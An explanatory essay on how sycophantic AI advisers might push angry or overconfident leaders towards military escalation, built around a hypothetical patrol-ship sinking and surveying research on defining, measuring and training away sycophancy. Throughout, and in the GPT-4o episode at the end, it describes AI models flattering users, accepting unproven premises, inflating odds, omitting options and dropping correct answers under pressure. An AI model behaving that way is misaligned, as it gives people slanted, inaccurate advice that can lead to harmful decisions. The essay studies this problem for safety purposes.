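# Sycophantic AI advisers and leaders inclined to escalate

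## Leaders, advisers and AI models in a crisis

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok tend to agree with the people who use them. Some heads of government now use them too, and an assistant that counsels an angry or overconfident leader might push that leader further towards force. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warned that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". *Digital Yes-Men*, a paper on military AI, similarly argues that agreeable systems in armed forces worsen users' existing biases, and that over time whole organisations come to trust the systems too much.

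In a hypothetical case, a president learns at three in the morning that a patrol ship has sunk near a reef that a neighbouring state also claims, killing thirty-one sailors. The navy suspects a torpedo but has not ruled out a drifting mine, and the neighbour denies involvement. Before the defence minister arrives, the president tells an AI model that the neighbour murdered the sailors, that it sees restraint as weakness, and that the response has to be a strike on the neighbour's nearest naval base. The president then asks the model why this is the right response.

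The reply appears within seconds and reads like a good staff paper. It contains a word of sympathy, a case for a limited strike at dawn, a passage on the right of self-defence, two precedents in which a quick strike ended a dispute, and a short paragraph on risks. The law and the history are accurate. But the argument rests on the assumption that the neighbour sank the ship, which nobody yet knows, and only one sentence covers what the neighbour would do next. When the minister comes in with the theory that the ship hit a mine, the president already has arguments against waiting and the impression that they came from a neutral source.

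The wording of the question strongly influenced the answer. TechTarget, a trade publication, writes of company executives that a prompt such as "explain why divestment is correct" already contains its conclusion, whereas a neutral prompt would ask for an assessment of several options and of the evidence needed to choose among them. The president could have asked for a comparison of striking, protesting and waiting, but people who have just lost thirty-one sailors may not phrase the question that way.

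Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, described a public dispute over a domestic matter in South Korea. The question was whether cabinet meetings should include the chiefs of investigative agencies, and President Lee Jae Myung shared an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his view. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, also consulted Gemini, received a warning about the agencies' political neutrality, and accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response. She may have been right, but the conflicting answers do not prove it, because chatbots can give different responses to the same question.

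### Crisis, escalation and concession

Scholars of international relations use the word "crisis" fairly strictly. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, count a state as in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Because this definition depends on perception, the president's country is in a crisis from the moment the president believes that the neighbour attacked, even if a mine sank the ship. An adviser can therefore deepen or ease a crisis by changing what the leader perceives, even if the facts at sea stay the same.

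Many crises end without violence. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. *Back to the Brink*, a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, used a smaller set of just over 450 and found that 45 per cent involved no violence. So when a crisis begins, leaders and their advisers usually still have something to decide.

Escalation here means a step that raises the level of threat or force in a dispute between states. Such steps range from small ones, such as putting the fleet on alert, to large ones, such as bombing the naval base. Cold War strategists pictured them as rungs on a ladder. Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder had 44 rungs, more than half of them involving nuclear weapons. The picture can mislead because the two sides often don't see the same rungs. HCSS describes escalation as a change in one state's behaviour that crosses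 a threshold in the eyes of at least one of the parties, and the parties can disagree about where the threshold lies. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in western Bosnia purely because the weapon suited the job, but Bosnian Serb leaders took it as a major escalation. Similarly, the president may consider the "limited strike at dawn" in the staff paper limited, but the neighbour may judge it differently.

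A concession is something a state gives up, or offers to give up, because the other side wants it. It might be an apology, a withdrawal of ships from the reef, or a softening of the claim to it. A state also has many options between concession and escalation, such as a protest, a telephone call to the other capital, a joint inquiry into the sinking, or a day's delay.

Escalation is not always a mistake. HCSS describes crisis management as balancing the prevention of war against the protection of a state's core values and interests, and a government that conceded to every threat would protect very little. The neighbour may indeed have fired a torpedo, and may fire another. The worry about AI advice is that a leader will move towards force because an adviser agreed, when the evidence gave no reason to.

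### What advisers are for

Political scientists often use two terms from economics for the relationship between leaders and their staffs. The principal is the person an adviser serves, here usually a head of government or a senior commander, and the adviser is the agent. *Informing the Leader*, a study of bureaucracies in international conflict, starts from the fact that agents come to know more than the principal does. Agents also know different things from one another, since defence officials build up expertise on an adversary's military while foreign ministry officials gather other kinds of information. On the night of the sinking, an admiral might know how torpedo damage differs from mine damage, and an ambassador might know whether the neighbour's government fully controls its own navy.

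According to Jost (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, advisers filter information, frame the options and argue for policies, though the leader keeps the final say and designs the process for getting advice. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, which draws on 2,685 deliberations involving US presidents, argues that advisers' predispositions about the use of force also shape what states do.

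Jost distinguishes three ways advisers exert influence: offering counsel, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. An AI model can offer counsel. It can also affect the agenda, at least in that the president reads the options on its list first. It is harder to imagine an AI model applying political pressure. A defence minister who thinks the strike is folly can threaten to resign or rally the rest of the cabinet, and the president has to take that into account. If an AI model objects, the president can close the tablet without political consequences.

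### What a language model is

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. It can therefore answer questions, and current models do this well enough to draft legal arguments or military options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks such models might do for political and strategic decision-makers, including summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. It also notes that speed and lack of emotion, which people often count as strengths of AI, may be weaknesses in a crisis, because bargaining often requires leaders to imagine themselves in their opponents' position or to slow down until tempers cool.

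The admiral has seen the sonar record. Unless someone connects the model to other sources, its only information about this sinking is what the president typed, which is that the neighbour did it. This reverses the usual relation between principal and agent, because the president supplies the facts and the model writes the prose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions military commanders that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

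*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes military tools that combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts to offer officers ranked targets or courses of action. Armed forces already use such tools in operations. A head of government with a chatbot and a targeting officer with a decision-support system are in quite different positions, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

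AI models' tendency to agree probably comes largely from how developers train them to be assistants. In human-feedback training, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to give answers that people, or a second model that predicts their ratings, would favour. If people prefer answers that affirm them, the training rewards affirmation. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, argues that assistants then become more likely to echo users' beliefs and even to encourage risky actions, because such replies tend to score well in short-term evaluations. Researchers call this sycophancy, which roughly means shifting advice towards what the person being advised believes or wants when the facts do not justify it.

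### The argument in five premises

The fear that AI advice will make war likelier can now be set out as a chain:

1. Assistants trained on people's approval lean towards the user's view.
2. They still do so when the user is an angry, overconfident or unyielding leader in a crisis.
3. Leaders or their staffs consult such assistants on decisions about force and concession.
4. The agreement changes their judgement, compared with deciding without the AI.
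5. The change makes escalation likelier.

The argument needs all five premises, and any one could be false while the others are true, so a reader who finds each premise plausible should be a good deal less sure of the conclusion than of any single premise. For example, if each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). These figures are only an illustration, and a one-in-three chance that AI advice makes war more likely would still be alarming.

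There is a gap between premises 1 and 2. An assistant might side with users in quarrels with their flatmates and still respond cautiously to a request for a bombing plan, because its developer trained it to be careful about violence. Agreement in everyday conversation is evidence about what happens in a crisis, but someone has to check whether the pattern holds there.

Premise 3 concerns what people in government do, and much of what the public knows about that comes from journalists. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* account of a December 2025 meeting at which Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, the answer was that Maduro was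 deeply unpopular and that many people would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, celebrations broke out, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

In this case a leader consulted a chatbot on a matter close to the use of force, which bears directly on premise 3. It gives little support to the other premises. The answer may simply have been a fair forecast, and The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have asked the White House to preserve any such exchanges as presidential records, which might eventually let historians learn more.

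Premise 4 makes a comparison, so a president who strikes after reading an agreeable staff paper is not enough to support it, since that president might have struck anyway. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model's language was measurably sycophantic, yet the choices of people who consulted it moved closer together on average and were more accurate where a correct answer existed. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that even brief exchanges with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Neither experiment tested heads of government.

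Even a real change in a leader's judgement need not lead to escalation. The cabinet may refuse to go along, or the president may already have been so set on a strike that extra conviction makes no difference. A sycophantic adviser also agrees with whichever leader it serves, so it would give a leader inclined to concede good reasons to concede. The argument therefore applies to leaders with an escalatory preference, meaning that they lean towards threats or force and against concession. How worrying it is depends partly on how often such leaders are in charge during crises.

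The evidence for the five premises differs in kind and strength. Researchers can test a model's tendency to agree with users directly, thousands of times, and can run experiments on how ordinary people respond to it. It is much harder to find out what presidents ask in private. Nobody can run the same crisis with and without the AI, so evidence for the last premise has to come from history, simulation and inference.

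AI could also bring a war closer without sycophancy. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's account that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated that it carried components for nuclear weapons. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the material, and officials called off the operation when they found out. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot was agreeing with anyone. A model might also recommend force to hawks and doves alike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy and a bias towards escalation as separate ways for a system to fail, and each would need a different remedy.

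AI advice might also help. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, suggested that AI systems, used effectively, can challenge leaders' underlying assumptions in a crisis, but that they might instead worsen groupthink, in which a close group's desire for agreement stops it from weighing alternatives. In the invented case, an aide could have asked the same model what else might sink a patrol ship near a reef, and prepared a page on drifting mines before the minister arrived.

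## What makes an adviser sycophantic

An adviser is sycophantic when a leader's opinion changes its advice and makes that advice worse. How often a model agrees with people is a poor measure of sycophancy, because advisers often agree with leaders who are right. Suppose a president believes that a neighbouring country sank a patrol ship. If a hydrophone recorded a torpedo's motor seconds before the ship sank, a model should tell the president that the neighbour probably attacked.

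### Three conditions

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, count a reply as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a leading question; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move makes the reply less accurate or less independent. They list six kinds of damage: the reply can depart from the facts, accept a premise without examining it, sound surer than the evidence allows, abandon the model's own reasoning, omit a correction it should have made, or leave out alternatives that a balanced answer would include.

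The staff paper that the president received at three in the morning seems to meet all three. The cue was the claim that the neighbour had murdered the sailors. The paper built on that claim without examining it, and made no case for protesting or waiting. *Digital Yes-Men* defines a sycophantic AI more simply, as one that aligns its output with the user's view even if that view is incorrect. This definition is hard to apply when nobody knows what sank the ship. If the neighbour did fire a torpedo, the paper may contain no false statements, but it was still bad advice when the president read it.

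One reply can't show that the model changed its advice to suit the user, though, because it might have given anyone the same advice. Li and colleagues suggest rewriting the prompt. In one example, a user insists that everyone at a meeting disliked an idea. A neutral version mentions only that people were quiet, and a reversed version adds that the user may be reading too much into it. An aide could do the same with the sinking, asking once without suggesting a cause and once as a president who suspects a mine.

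The definition has had little testing. Three annotators, two of whom helped write the paper, applied it to 48 invented conversations, and pairs of annotators gave the same final label about 86 per cent of the time. They agreed least on whether the user had given a cue. That could be a problem with leaders, whose leanings may show in their tone or in what they leave out.

### Disputes over the word

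Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful to gain an advantage. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects that language models have no interests and no concept of advantage, and proposes the word "complacent" instead. Most researchers have already dropped the motive from the definition and use "sycophantic" to describe a pattern in what models write. The objection is a fair warning against imagining that a model is scheming, but a president gets the same bad advice whichever word is used.

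Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make a more practical criticism in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. Sycophancy is supposed to involve winning people's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the replies. Researchers mostly fed models prompts and scored the output automatically. Batzner and colleagues recommend either asking people or using a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

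In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) partly answered this by having 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters tended to dislike obsequious chatbots and like excited ones, but their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. That is slightly worrying because uncritical agreement could do the most harm in a crisis. But the raters were reading other people's conversations. The person whose opinion the chatbot affirms may not notice anything wrong, so the president would be a poor judge of whether the staff paper was sycophantic.

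Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94 per cent agreed that it is a significant problem in current AI systems. But when the same experts rated 24 specific behaviours, their judgements differed widely. Benchmarks differ too. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. A developer's announcement that a model has become less sycophantic therefore means little unless readers know which behaviour the developer measured.

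### Forms it takes in counsel

Open agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to spot. The president proposes a strike and the model endorses it, or the model advises waiting and then reverses itself when the president objects, even though it has no new information. Of the 24 behaviours in the survey by Ye and colleagues, experts gave the highest rating to switching from a correct position to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. Open agreement is also the most studied form. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with errors that someone could check. Only 16 covered subtler methods, such as framing, selective evidence and omission, that favour a user's opinion on matters of judgement. These are probably closer to what a head of government would encounter.

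Selective evidence can mislead even a careful reader. The staff paper cited two precedents in which a quick strike ended a dispute. Suppose there have been twenty such strikes, of which ten ended the dispute and ten widened it. Two precedents drawn at random would both be successes a little less than one time in four, so a president who took them for a fair sample would reasonably become more confident, even without being angry or biased. But a model that looks only for successes will find two every time, so its examples carry no information about whether strikes work. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues formally that a perfectly rational person who assumes the examples are a fair sample will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

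An AI adviser can also use its influence over the agenda to please a leader, by leaving out options the leader wouldn't like. For example, a paper might seem to offer a choice because it compares a strike at dawn, a strike at noon and a larger strike the next day, but leave out a joint inquiry into the sinking.

A sycophantic adviser may also inflate the odds. A model might put the chance that a strike ends the dispute at 50 per cent when a neutral staff officer asks, and at 70 per cent when the president does. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives a civilian example of such partial deference. A boss is convinced that a deal will close, and an employee who is nearly certain it won't moves partway toward the boss's view by replying that things "might not work out but there is still hope".

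Most people associate sycophancy with praise, as when a model commends the president's resolve. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats flattery and unjustified agreement as separate behaviours, and Ye and colleagues report that researchers can strengthen or weaken either one in a model without changing the other. A developer could therefore remove the compliments and leave the agreement in place. The president's staff paper contained no praise, which may have made it more convincing.

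### What to keep apart from it

Carrying out a decision is not sycophancy. If the president and cabinet have ordered a strike and an official asks the model to draft the letter informing the United Nations, the model can do so without questioning the decision again. If the letter would present an unproven attack as fact, the model should still point that out, because it is a flaw in the letter whoever ordered it.

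Empathy is not sycophancy either. A sentence of sympathy for thirty-one dead sailors doesn't make the advice to the president less accurate, so it doesn't meet the last of Li and colleagues' conditions for sycophancy. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since Rehani and colleagues found that people consistently rated the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic.

Personalisation means fitting an answer to the person. A model might usefully give a former general the ranges of the missiles and a former judge the law of self-defence. But if it also advised the general to strike and the judge to wait, on the same facts and with the same goals, that would suggest sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues note that a common kind of test, in which the prompt begins with a short biography of the user, can confuse personalisation with sycophancy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) treats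 personalisation as a separate dimension that cuts across the types of sycophancy.

A plain factual error, such as placing a naval base on the wrong coast, would appear in the reply to any user. To exclude errors caused by ignorance, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has expressed a view. This works for quiz questions, but most of the questions that matter in a crisis don't have known answers yet.

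Baseline hawkishness is how often a model recommends escalation when the person it advises has stated no view. A model that recommends strikes to everyone it advises, whatever their views, isn't sycophantic, though it may be more dangerous than a model that is.

Sycophancy is hardest to distinguish from justified updating, because a leader's opinion is itself evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model initially gives a 50 per cent chance that a torpedo, rather than a mine, killed thirty-one sailors. The president, angry at the loss, might feel certain of an attack in 90 per cent of cases where a torpedo was the cause and 70 per cent of cases where a mine was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then puts the chance of a torpedo at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. A recording of a torpedo's motor, which might turn up in 90 per cent of torpedo cases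 and 5 per cent of mine cases, would instead raise it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent. A small move towards the president's view is therefore reasonable, but a model that went to 95 per cent on the president's certainty alone would be giving an angry leader's opinion as much weight as the recording.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate sycophancy from justified updating by asking a model for a probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. If the probability shifts more when the opinion is the user's, the paper counts the difference as sycophancy. This is sensible for most users, but a president may know more than an unnamed third party, so some of the difference could be justified.

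In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) doubt that deference on factual questions has much to do with pleasing the user. They asked four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim endorsing a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how much they deferred to the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, including the user's.

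If that is right, a confident memo from an overzealous intelligence officer could sway the model as easily as the president could, and "yes-man" is a slightly misleading term. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism causes flattery or excessive validation, so the older explanation may still hold for those.

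### Serving a leader's aims and echoing a leader's beliefs

An AI built to serve a leader faithfully can still disagree with the leader, because it can be loyal to the leader's aims while disputing the leader's beliefs.

The president wants to keep the reef, protect the surviving sailors, and deter the neighbour from trying anything similar. The president also believes that the neighbour sank the ship, that it takes restraint for weakness, and that one strike will settle the matter. The case for the strike depends on both the aims and the beliefs. If a mine sank the ship, nobody torpedoed it, so bombing the naval base would not deter a repeat and would endanger the surviving sailors. An adviser who cared only about the president's aims would immediately mention that a mine may have sunk the ship. Accepting the president's beliefs without comment would serve those aims badly if the beliefs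 were wrong.

This also clears up an ambiguity in the definition of sycophancy as shifting advice towards what the principal "believes or wants" without justification. Leaders want outcomes, such as a secure reef, but they may also want to hear a particular answer. Advice should follow the outcomes they want. If one leader would accept heavy losses to hold the reef and another would not, they may deserve different advice on the same facts, and a model that gave it wouldn't be flattering either of them.

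Some statements are hard to classify as aims or beliefs. "We must never look weak" could be an aim, if the president values the country's standing for its own sake, or a belief that looking weak invites attack. An adviser can often find out by asking whether the president would still want the strike if it made a second attack more likely. If the answer is no, the statement was a belief, and evidence can support or undermine it.

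A faithful adviser is not necessarily peaceful. If a leader wanted a neighbouring country's territory and accurately understood how to take it, a model that helped would be dangerous but not sycophantic.

### Measuring it with paired prompts

A paired-prompt test puts the same question to a model twice and changes only the principal's stated leaning. The facts and the principal's aims stay the same. In a crisis, the simplest score is the rate at which the model recommends escalation to a hawkish principal minus the rate at which it recommends it to a dovish one. A third version with no stated view gives the baseline hawkishness. Here are two invented models:

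| | Hawkish principal | No view stated | Dovish principal | Hawk minus dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40 points |
| Model Y | 55% | 52% | 50% | 5 points |

X is more sycophantic and Y is more hawkish. A hawkish president would hardly notice the difference, since X would recommend escalation 60 per cent of the time and Y 55 per cent. If staff kept the president's opinion out of the prompt, X's rate would fall to 40 per cent but Y's only to 52, so Y needs a different remedy. A dovish president would get very different advice from the two models. Whether a model that echoes hawks and doves equally makes war more likely overall is a separate question.

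The same gap can come from encouraging hawks or from reassuring doves. A model with rates of 60, 40 and 40 per cent has a gap of 20 points only because it encourages hawks, while one with rates of 40, 40 and 20 per cent has the same gap only because it reassures doves. Anyone worried about escalation therefore needs to see all three rates.

Chance also affects these gaps, because models can answer the same question differently each time. With 100 runs of each version, Y's gap of 5 points would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. X's gap of 40 points would clearly not be. Bringing the standard error for Y below 2 points would take about 1,250 runs of each version.

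A low score isn't always good, since a model that ignores everything the president types would score zero. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires a model's answers both to stay the same when someone merely asserts authority and to change when the evidence does. A tester could add the sonar record to both prompts and check that the advice changes. Shapira and colleagues found that these two properties can conflict. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5, and the suggestion was correct on half the questions.

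Counting recommendations also misses the quieter forms of sycophancy. A model could advise both presidents to wait and still give the hawkish one three reasons to doubt the advice. Botas and colleagues built a graded version of the test that catches some of this. They wrote more than 11,000 prompts about 349 factual claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and had other AI models estimate how much support each prompt and each reply expressed for the claim. For each claim they then fitted a line:

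logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here v is the probability that the user seems to assign to the claim in the prompt, c is the probability that the model seems to assign to it in the reply, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The intercept α measures the support a model expresses when the user seems undecided, like baseline hawkishness for escalation. The slope β measures how much the reply shifts with the user's attitude, and the score is β times 100. A model that expresses 50 per cent confidence to an undecided user would express about 61 per cent to a user who seems 90 per cent sure if its score is 20, and about 82 per cent if its score is 70.

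In August 2026, scores for leading models in ordinary conversation ranged from 1, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. All 18 models tested scored higher when users gave instructions instead of asking questions. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. The claims weren't about military crises, so these figures don't show how the same models would advise the president. They do suggest that it matters a good deal whether a request is a question or an instruction, such as "explain why this is the right response."

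### Hard cases

Suppose the president asks only for the best case for a strike. Botas and colleagues compare two such requests. Someone preparing for a debate asks for talking points in favour of school uniforms, and a one-sided answer is fine. A doctor says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge, and a model that thinks the doctor has misread the symptoms should say so. If the foreign minister is writing the case against the strike, the model can write a strong brief for it, as a lawyer would. If the president is alone at three in the morning, the brief may be all he or she reads. The model should still write it, but add that it gives one side of the argument and that nobody has confirmed that an attack took place. The model can write the brief without being sycophantic, but it would be sycophantic to inflate the odds of success or pass over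 the unproven premise.

A leader can also be angry and right. If the sonar record shows a torpedo, a model that agrees with a furious president about who sank the ship is following the evidence, and disagreeing to prove its independence would be bad advice. Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on the evidence available at the time. Shapira and colleagues judge a model's change of answer by this standard because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can turn out to be true. So if the president had only a hunch, a model that endorsed it was sycophantic even if divers later found torpedo fragments. Being right about the culprit also doesn't make the president right about the strike, and a model that moved from one to the other without argument would again be echoing the president.

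Secret intelligence is a harder case because the model can't check it. The president might type that the neighbour's submarine reported a hit in an intercepted message. Leaders do know such things, so a model that gave the claim no weight would be useless to them, but anyone can type the same sentence. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, most models shifted nearly as much when a user said a lookup tool had returned an answer as when the tool itself returned it. The best reply is probably conditional. It would say that an attack is very likely if the intercept is genuine and refers to this ship, and explain what would confirm it. A model that shifts its advice on those terms is responding to evidence. It is being sycophantic if it drops the condition later in the reply, or if it shifts as far for a president who types only "trust me, I know".

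The last case is a president who dreads war and has decided that a mine was the cause and that the neighbour will calm down if left alone. The model agrees, cites two disputes that faded away, and doesn't mention that the neighbour's fleet has put to sea. This is as sycophantic as the paper in favour of a strike. It may do less harm that night, or it may leave a second patrol ship near the reef without a warning. If only hawks could have sycophantic advisers, the word would mean little more than advice that doves dislike, so the case belongs here even though people who fear escalation may be tempted to excuse it.

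## How training for approval produces agreement, and how far it can be reduced

The first premise of the argument is that assistants trained on people's approval lean towards the user's view. By a simple calculation, even a preference for agreement that people would hardly notice in themselves can produce a model that agrees most of the time. But in real training, the same mechanism sometimes pushes a model towards correcting people.

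### From two answers to a trained assistant

An assistant starts as a model that predicts text. Its developer trains it on examples of good answers, then on rewards. In the reward stage, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT. The scores are meant to reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

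Many scores come from people's comparisons of two replies. Nobody can rate every reply a model writes during training, so the developer fits a reward model to the raters' choices. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and the usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal rewards, raters should choose each half the time. They should choose the one with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 88 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 2.

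Suppose raters compare two equally well-written replies to user messages that contain a mistake, one agreeing with the mistake and the other correcting it. They pick the agreeing reply 55 times out of 100. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, so it has learned a slight, unintended preference for agreement.

The developer next trains the assistant to earn high rewards without straying too far from the model it started as. In the idealised case, the result is:

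new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes. If the model initially agreed with mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, then a reward difference of 0.20 has these effects:

| Training pressure (β) | Replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters were close to indifferent, but training made the model strongly favour one reply. Training favours whichever reply scores higher, and under enough training pressure a narrow lead has as much effect as a wide one. The same effect can favour honesty. If raters had picked the correction 55 times out of 100, training at β = 10 would have cut agreement from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

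*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this. Under light training, agreement with false beliefs rises if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can increase such agreement even if the typical agreeing reply scores lower than the typical correcting one. A polished staff paper built on an unproven premise might be one of these high-scoring replies.

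The effect is also largest when the starting model has a substantial chance of either agreeing or disagreeing. In the example above, a model that initially agreed only 2 per cent of the time would reach 13 per cent at β = 10, not 76. This is more reassuring for settled facts, such as the location of a naval base, than for open questions, such as what sank the ship on a night when nobody knows the cause.

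Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added pressure from a user who was wrong, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When they used the reward model to pick the best of a growing number of replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Although the correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, a model that had gone through the full training was more sycophantic overall than the version that had not.

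### How much people reward agreement

The best-known evidence that people reward agreement dates from 2023. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. The assistants were more positive about an argument if the user claimed to like it. They gave up correct answers when the user doubted them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27 per cent. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

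Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the labels to predict which reply the crowdworkers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. The crowdworkers apparently liked both honesty and agreement, which is a problem only when an honest reply has to disagree with the user.

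The next experiment forced that choice, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to help train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues selected each from 4,096 attempts. Still, an adviser who tells the president only "we don't know that" may well lose out to one who argues fluently for a strike.

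Training for approval was only part of the cause. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the stage that trains on rewards, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, presumably in part because it had been trained to imitate human text and example answers. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several replies from another model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased.

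*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) further weakens the simple explanation. The researchers, mostly at Meta, graded how agreeable replies were in three collections of human preferences and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. The gap was often widest where the user was right.

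The collections of ratings differed most on claims that did not deserve agreement. When users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

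A gap of 10.6 points means that, excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59 per cent of the time, more than the 55 per cent in the worked example. The main question is whether a reward model learns to favour agreement only when the person is right, or whether or not they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it may learn to favour agreement in general, but they did not train a model on these collections to find out.

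### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to publicly withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, by the company's own account went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

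The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that stored memories about users made the sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

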